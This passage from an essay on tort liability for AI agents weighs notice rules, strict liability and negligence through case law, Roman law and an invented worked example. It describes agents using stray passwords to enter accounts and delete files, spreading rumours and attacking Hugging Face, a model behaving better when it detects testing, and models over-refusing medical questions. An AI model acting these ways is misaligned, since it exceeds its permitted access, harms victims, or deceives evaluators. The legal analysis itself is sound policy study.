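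Patent law provides more direct evidence about notice because it allows extra damages for knowing infringement. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission reported that some companies avoided reading their competitors' patents for fear of those damages. The tobacco industry provides another example. Victor DeNoble, who had studied nicotine's effects on rats at Philip Morris, told Congress in 1994 that the company had closed his laboratory ten years earlier. He testified that a manager had told him the laboratory's findings would not help the company in litigation.

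None of this measures how much testing AI developers would give up. The leading developers have so far tested extensively and published many of their results, but no jury has yet made one pay damages because of what its own tests revealed. Smaller companies may be a greater concern. Figueroa and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that nearly 90 percent of AI companies do no research into responsible AI.

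### Ways to protect or require testing

Constructive notice removes the reward for ignorance if the court can work out what a reasonable test would have found. That is easy for a growling dog but difficult for an AI agent, because the developer never ran the relevant test and may have withdrawn that version of the model before trial. In the first example, if only one victim in ten could prove what the developer should have known, the developer would expect to pay for 10 percent of the harm and still wouldn't test. Constructive notice also rarely supports punitive damages.

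Under a legal duty to test, failing to investigate would itself be a wrong. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability rules must make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which uses lawsuits to produce the missing research. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it wrongfully injured somebody and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. But a developer that must test can still choose tests it expects to pass. A detailed list of required tests would prevent that, but would soon be out of date. According to Wagner, the EPA had the power to order tests of chemicals, but by 1989 it had received complete data on only six.

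If an outside organisation must evaluate every model, the developer can no longer choose not to know. But few people have the skills to do this, and many of them have worked for the developers. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations and may still own shares in those companies. These organisations also need the developers' permission to study the models, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers. A government body with a legal right of access would not need permission, but it would still need to test safely, which AISI failed to do in July 2026.

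Another approach is to keep internal safety reports out of court. A 2005 federal law does this for analyses that American hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but not for the original medical records. A similar rule for AI might protect a researcher's memo about why an agent uses stray passwords, but not the log of it doing so. Judges have been reluctant to create such privileges themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already have good reasons to carry them out.

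Such a privilege is particularly awkward under a notice rule because it hides the fact that liability depends on. If the memo is the only proof that the developer knew, a victim who can't use it may recover no more than if the developer had never run the test. The developer could then test with little legal risk, but it would also face less risk if it ignored the results.

Safe harbours reward companies or people for coming forward. An American pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976. The scheme works partly because victims lose nothing by it. It doesn't cover accidents, and pilots can still be sued.

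A safe harbour against damages is more dangerous. In the original example, a developer that owed nothing after disclosing a problem could spend 1 on testing the agent, publish the bad result and skip the repair, leaving the expected harm at 20. The rabbis' exemption for the owner of a tam who confessed has the same weakness, since confessing did not make up for the loss of the ox. A safe harbour should therefore require the developer to repair the problem, or at least to withdraw or restrict the agent until it can. Even then, victims would still pay for any harm the repair didn't prevent.

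Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also protects repairs. A victim can't use a safety improvement made after the accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Otherwise a developer might hesitate to add a restriction on stray passwords while the photographer's lawsuit was in progress. But the rule protects the company only against claims by people who were hurt before the repair, and it doesn't necessarily cover the investigation that led to the repair. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), an appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test the manufacturer did after a crash. This distinction can give a company a reason to repair a product without finding out exactly what was wrong with it.

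California courts don't apply their version of the rule to strict product liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court thought it unrealistic that a mass manufacturer would leave its product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence.

### Would strict liability solve the problem?

If developers had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, the share *s* would be 100 percent. Not testing would cost the developer in the first example 20, so it would spend the 3. Its knowledge wouldn't affect how much compensation it owed, so it would have no reason to avoid learning about dangers it could cheaply repair. This is a good argument for strict liability, and it follows directly from Shavell's analysis.

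Ramakrishnan accepts it only in part. Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a danger can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks that would sacrifice too much, especially since compensation alone can leave companies with too little incentive to be careful.

He also argues that evidence linking a company's product to a harm is more dangerous to the company under strict liability, because victims have to prove little else to be paid. Suppose a developer could publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it. If a criminal then uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show who used it for the attack. Publishing the weights might therefore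 protect the developer from liability while increasing the risk to the public. A negligence rule at least discourages this, because a jury could find the developer careless for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

In the worked example, if only one victim in ten can trace the harm to the developer, full strict liability costs an ignorant developer 2 on average, which is less than the 3 it would spend on testing and repair. Not testing is also cheaper if the developer has too few assets. A company with assets of 12 can't lose more than 12, so not testing costs it at most 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 on average.

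A developer may also worry that its test results will leak. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* considers harms that nobody can discover until some consumers have suffered them. Under strict liability, the seller might test too little because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. Or it might secretly test too much so that it could withdraw or repair the product before the public noticed the harm. Lee finds that immunity for these unknowable harms can remove this distortion in testing, though it would leave the earliest victims without compensation.

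Insurance can weaken the incentive to learn about risk under any liability rule. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) points out that a company that hasn't investigated its risk can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. A company that investigates first may learn that it is a high risk and must pay more. If it dislikes uncertainty, it may prefer to pay the average price and not investigate, even though the information would help it prevent accidents. Insurers could respond by charging more to developers that haven't tested, provided they could tell which ones had.

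Some dangers come to light only when people use a product. Goeschl and Pfrommer show that strict liability can deter people from adopting a new technology whose early use would have revealed its risks to everyone. A carefully designed negligence rule can do better, although people harmed during the early period may receive no compensation.

Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before release, with a law that requires developers to investigate their models and gives independent parties the power to check that they have. His objection to strict liability is weaker for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, because victims should be able to trace what it did if the developer keeps logs. Under strict liability, a developer couldn't escape liability by failing to test, but it might still do so by not keeping those logs.

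## How a notice rule for AI agents could be designed

Proposals to treat machines like animals are older than today's AI agents. In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu suggested that the law should treat robots that injure people much as it treats domestic animals that do. In a paper a year later, they and a co-author distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and, with dangerous dogs in mind, suggested banning or restricting the dangerous ones.

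In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook proposes adapting England's Animals Act to AI agents and treating the user as the agent's keeper. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous, and then lost control of it, would be strictly liable for the harm it did. The user might know of the danger because the agent had a history of criminal behavior or lacked safeguards.

Krook calls such an agent a "dangerous species", but under the Act the keeper's knowledge matters only for animals outside that class. His version is therefore closer to the rule for horses than the one for tigers. He acknowledges that it is weak when an agent has never misbehaved before, because the user may honestly not know it is dangerous. Users are also often poorly placed to act as keepers, since some can't stop an agent mid-task.

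In a scheme he explained to the Harvard Gazette, Jordi Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether a responsible owner controls them. Access to money, for example, makes an agent much more dangerous.

| | A clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount that the airline won't honour | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
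| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock would have different rules for each kind. A bank's website might turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, as a dog's collar does, and a shop might let agents browse but not buy. Identifying owners would also help a notice rule, because a person who sees an agent misbehave needs to know whom to warn.

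### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Critics think comparing robots with animals misleads people about legal liability. One difference is that a dog's keeper didn't design the dog, whereas a developer chooses the data and rewards that shape its model's behavior. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about agents that commit fraud, which is that the developer made the agent and did not merely engage it. A developer is more like a breeder who selects dogs for aggression than a family with a pet. This weakens the case for excusing the first harm, which depends on the owner having had no part in creating the danger.

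Copying agents further weakens the case for a one-free-bite rule. If a developer releases a faulty version on Monday, it may harm a thousand people before anyone reports the first case on Tuesday. Courts applying the rule would have to excuse all thousand harms or explain why only one victim goes without compensation. But copying also makes notice more useful, since one report is relevant to every copy.

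A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict every copy within hours of receiving notice. That justifies a stricter duty to act than the owner of a single dog has, with a short deadline. The duty doesn't help if the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can't restrict the copies that other people have downloaded.

### What a developer without notice should pay

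Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote about the New York and Rhode Island bills, would make developers pay from the first harm. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law imposes strict liability even on careful people. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues that current American law is flawed because victims must prove negligence and punitive damages are too hard to obtain. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents model legislation that would make the leading developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

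Punitive damages have an unusual purpose in Weil's proposal. Some catastrophes would be so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them, so he would charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that the same flaw has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that the developer can afford. If *q* is the chance of the catastrophe, *C* its cost and *p* the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive damages in the smaller case would be:

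*D* = *q* × *C* / *p*

That comes to $1 billion. Before the release, the developer would face a one-in-100 chance of paying it, an expected cost of $10 million. The calculation doesn't depend on what the developer knew.

Weil recognises that developers might respond by preventing only the smaller accidents, so he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. He also concedes that liability can deter only catastrophes associated with smaller, likelier incidents. A notice rule has the same limitation, because people often learn of the danger from those incidents.

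#### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. For example, if a developer must pay whenever someone misuses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine, it will train its model to refuse too many of these questions. Weil's answer is to subsidise beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to refuse a particular question.

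In another of his examples, a university takes a developer's model and carelessly trains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. That exception is a notice rule, but the notice concerns the deployer's carelessness rather than a danger in the model.

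Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. She lost because balls so rarely traveled that far, but Lord Reid said that a club should not play at all on a ground where it can't avoid putting others at substantial risk. A developer that released a model it couldn't make safe would be in a position similar to that of a club playing on such a ground. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would risk punitive damages if it argued in its defense that it couldn't make the model safe.

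#### A developer that cannot pay

Strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The first three columns below give his figures, and the last two are calculated from them and include the cost of the measures.

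| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but a self-interested developer would choose the basic ones. A negligence rule could lead it to choose the advanced measures instead. If a court would excuse any developer that had taken them, they would cost this one $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic ones. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, the rule would not be enough to make the developer choose the comprehensive measures, though he thinks it would encourage them. Even a developer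 certain to lose in court would save $140 million by choosing the basic ones.

Tripling the damages after notice would not help if they already exceed what the developer can pay. For harms this large, notice must have consequences before the catastrophe, such as a duty to restrict the model, which a regulator can enforce. Ramakrishnan also suggests making officers and directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent evaluators.

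Notice can even increase the danger, because a developer that learns it has already caused ruinous harm may take larger risks while the lawsuit is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability can have this effect. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now considers regulation urgent because dangerous capabilities are emerging. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejected the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

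#### When the behavior is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan's alternative to strict liability is a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. Clearly flawed behavior by the model, as in his example of the chatbot and the child, would be enough to take the victim's case to a jury. The jury could find for the victim but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

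He suggests defining a malfunction either as an act by a model that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. By either definition, an agent that enters a stranger's account with a password it found has malfunctioned. A medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably hasn't, so the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

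The doctrine partly replaces proof of notice. Ramakrishnan reasons that if a model malfunctions badly, its developer probably either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. The victim wouldn't have to find out which. This seems a better starting point than a pure scienter rule, under which the first victim would recover nothing unless the developer knew of the danger.

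### What notice would add to strict liability

If developers had to pay full compensation from the first harm, notice could still lead to punitive damages and help victims prove what caused the harm. Judges often accept weaker evidence of causation when the defendant's fault is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to turn back after learning that a sailor, last seen more than five hours earlier, was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but an appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages. Ramakrishnan expects judges to keep reasoning this way under strict liability, perhaps less openly.

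Notice might also let victims recover financial losses that negligence law usually excludes. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an investment bank's employee defrauded a third party. New York's highest court let the victim sue the bank for careless supervision, mainly because the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial. If courts extended this reasoning to software, a developer that knew its agent deceived people could have to compensate them for lost money, even without any injury or property damage.

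Strict liability also doesn't settle how the developer and deployer should share the cost. If both must pay the photographer, the one that ignored a warning should bear more of the loss, as in Roman law, where the co-owner who knew bore more. Above all, notice can create a duty to restrict the agent before it harms anyone else, which compensation alone does not.

### A capped fund for the deployer

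The Roman option is to cap what a deployer owes if it didn't know its agent was dangerous, and to remove the cap once it has notice of the danger. A slave's market value was a poor cap, and the price of an agent would be no better. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, examine a more promising Roman device, the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and trade with. People who did business with the slave could sue the master, but only up to the value of the fund. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital equivalent for AI.

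The cap did not apply when a master had appointed a slave to run a shop or a ship. The master then owed the whole debt for business within that appointment. Heine and Quintavalla suggest that an AI's owner could similarly be liable for the tasks the AI was supposed to do, and that the producer or programmer might be liable for anything else.

One of these remedies depended on whether the master knew about the trading. Suppose a slave's trading fund held 1,000 denarii, and the slave owed 600 to the master and 1,400 to outsiders. Normally, the master took his 600 first, leaving 400 for the outsiders. If he knew about the trading, he had to share the fund in proportion to what each was owed, so he would get 300 and the outsiders 700. A deployer that let a risky agent go on trading could lose its priority over other creditors in the same way.

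Heine and Quintavalla don't regard Roman law as a blueprint, and point out that slaves were human beings with far wider abilities than an AI system. The Roman remedies also concerned contracts. A merchant could ask about the size of a slave's fund before lending to him, but the photographer never agreed to deal with the agent. A legislature would therefore have to set the size of the fund for harm to strangers, or require insurance. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required cover rises with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

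If a cap on liability ends only when the deployer knows an agent is dangerous, deployers have a reason to avoid finding out. The cap would therefore also have to end on constructive notice, meaning when the deployer should have known, at least when the deployer controls the agent's log.

### What surrender could mean for software

If the firm surrendered its agent to the photographer, the photographer would get little of value, because the developer could keep selling identical copies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a similar problem with punishing AI. If the law punishes one running copy, the user can open another. Punishing the whole model would also take it away from people whose copies did nothing wrong.

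Withdrawing the version everywhere protects future victims but does not compensate the person already harmed. It can also hurt users. Ramakrishnan notes that some people compared OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025 to the death of a friend. Restricting the dangerous behavior would usually be a better first step, if the restriction works.

Deletion goes further, since the developer can't bring the model back. In 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had developed with users' pictures, after accusing it of deceiving users about facial recognition. But deleting a dangerous agent could destroy evidence. Anthropic learned a good deal about the Mythos 5 incident by replaying it with the same model, so a court should probably have someone keep a secure copy.

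Forfeiting the agent's revenue comes closest to what surrender did for the Roman victim. If 500 firms each pay $200 a month for the agent, one month's revenue is $100,000, which would cover the photographer's $40,000. Heine and Quintavalla describe a Roman remedy that made a master liable when he had benefited from a slave's transaction. They suggest a similar rule for when a person and an AI work together so closely that nobody can tell which was at fault. Forfeiture would be harder to apply to agents that earn nothing, such as the ones OpenAI was testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

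### One agent under a full rule

The following rule is invented, although parts of it come from the proposals above, and so are the companies and figures. Alder develops a model, and Birch sells a server-cleaning agent built on it. The rule applies when an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a human:

- A developer without notice pays the whole loss unless it proves that it took reasonable care, including proper testing. This is the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.
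- A deployer without notice pays whatever the developer does not owe, up to $25,000 for each victim, from a fund or insurance. This adapts the Roman cap.
- A company with notice owes the whole loss, however careful it was. It must also restrict, repair or withdraw the agent within seven days and warn the companies it supplies.
- A company that misses the deadline or conceals the danger owes three times the loss. The victim receives full compensation and the rest goes into a safety fund, an idea that Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses.

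On 4 March Birch's agent finds a password and deletes the photographer's archive, a loss of $40,000. Alder had run 10,000 tests with stray passwords within the agent's reach and seen no misuse, and it convinces the jury that the testing was reasonable care. Birch pays $25,000 and the photographer bears the remaining $15,000. If Alder hadn't tested, it would have owed the full $40,000.

On 10 March the photographer sends both companies the agent's log. The log counts as notice because it identifies the version and describes what the agent did. In this case the agent got into an account without permission, so the notice should also cover an agent that tricks a receptionist into revealing a password, but not one that steals money from an account it has permission to use.

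Within the week, Alder blocks the use of any password that the user hasn't supplied and warns every deployer. Birch switches the block off because it slows its agent down. On 2 April the agent destroys a dentist's records, which cost $60,000 to restore. Birch owes $180,000, of which the dentist receives $60,000. If Birch is bankrupt, Alder must pay the dentist, even though it did what the rule required. That is harsh, and ordinary negligence law might well excuse Alder. The argument for making Alder pay is that it could have built a block that deployers couldn't switch off, while the dentist had no way to prevent the loss.

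In June, Alder retrains the model and asks to be treated once more as a developer without notice. The old version passed 10,000 tests and still misbehaved, so another 10,000 clean runs would prove little. By the rule of three, 100,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 30 in a million, provided the tests resembled the photographer's case and the model didn't behave better because it detected that it was being tested. If Alder can show all of this, it regains the defence of reasonable care, but only for the new version.

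In September Alder licenses the old version to a new deployer, Cedar, without the block and without mentioning what happened in the spring. The agent causes a loss of $50,000. Alder owes $150,000, including full compensation for the victim, and Cedar owes nothing. If Alder had passed on the record, Cedar would have had notice from its first day, and its liability would have had no cap. The record stays with the version, as Rabbi Yosei thought an ox's record stayed with the ox, but Cedar's liability depends on what it knew or should have known.

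This rule gives Alder a good reason to test. A bad result takes away its defence of reasonable care, but it probably wouldn't have had that defence without testing. Alder has a reason not to test, however, when the restriction costs more than the harm it would prevent. If blocking stray passwords costs $200,000 a year and the expected harm is $120,000, Alder would save $80,000 a year by not testing and paying its victims. The legislature could remove this incentive by letting a developer that discloses the danger keep the agent running, as long as it pays for every loss in full. That might be acceptable for an agent that might delete files, because the developer can pay to restore them, but not for one that might kill someone.
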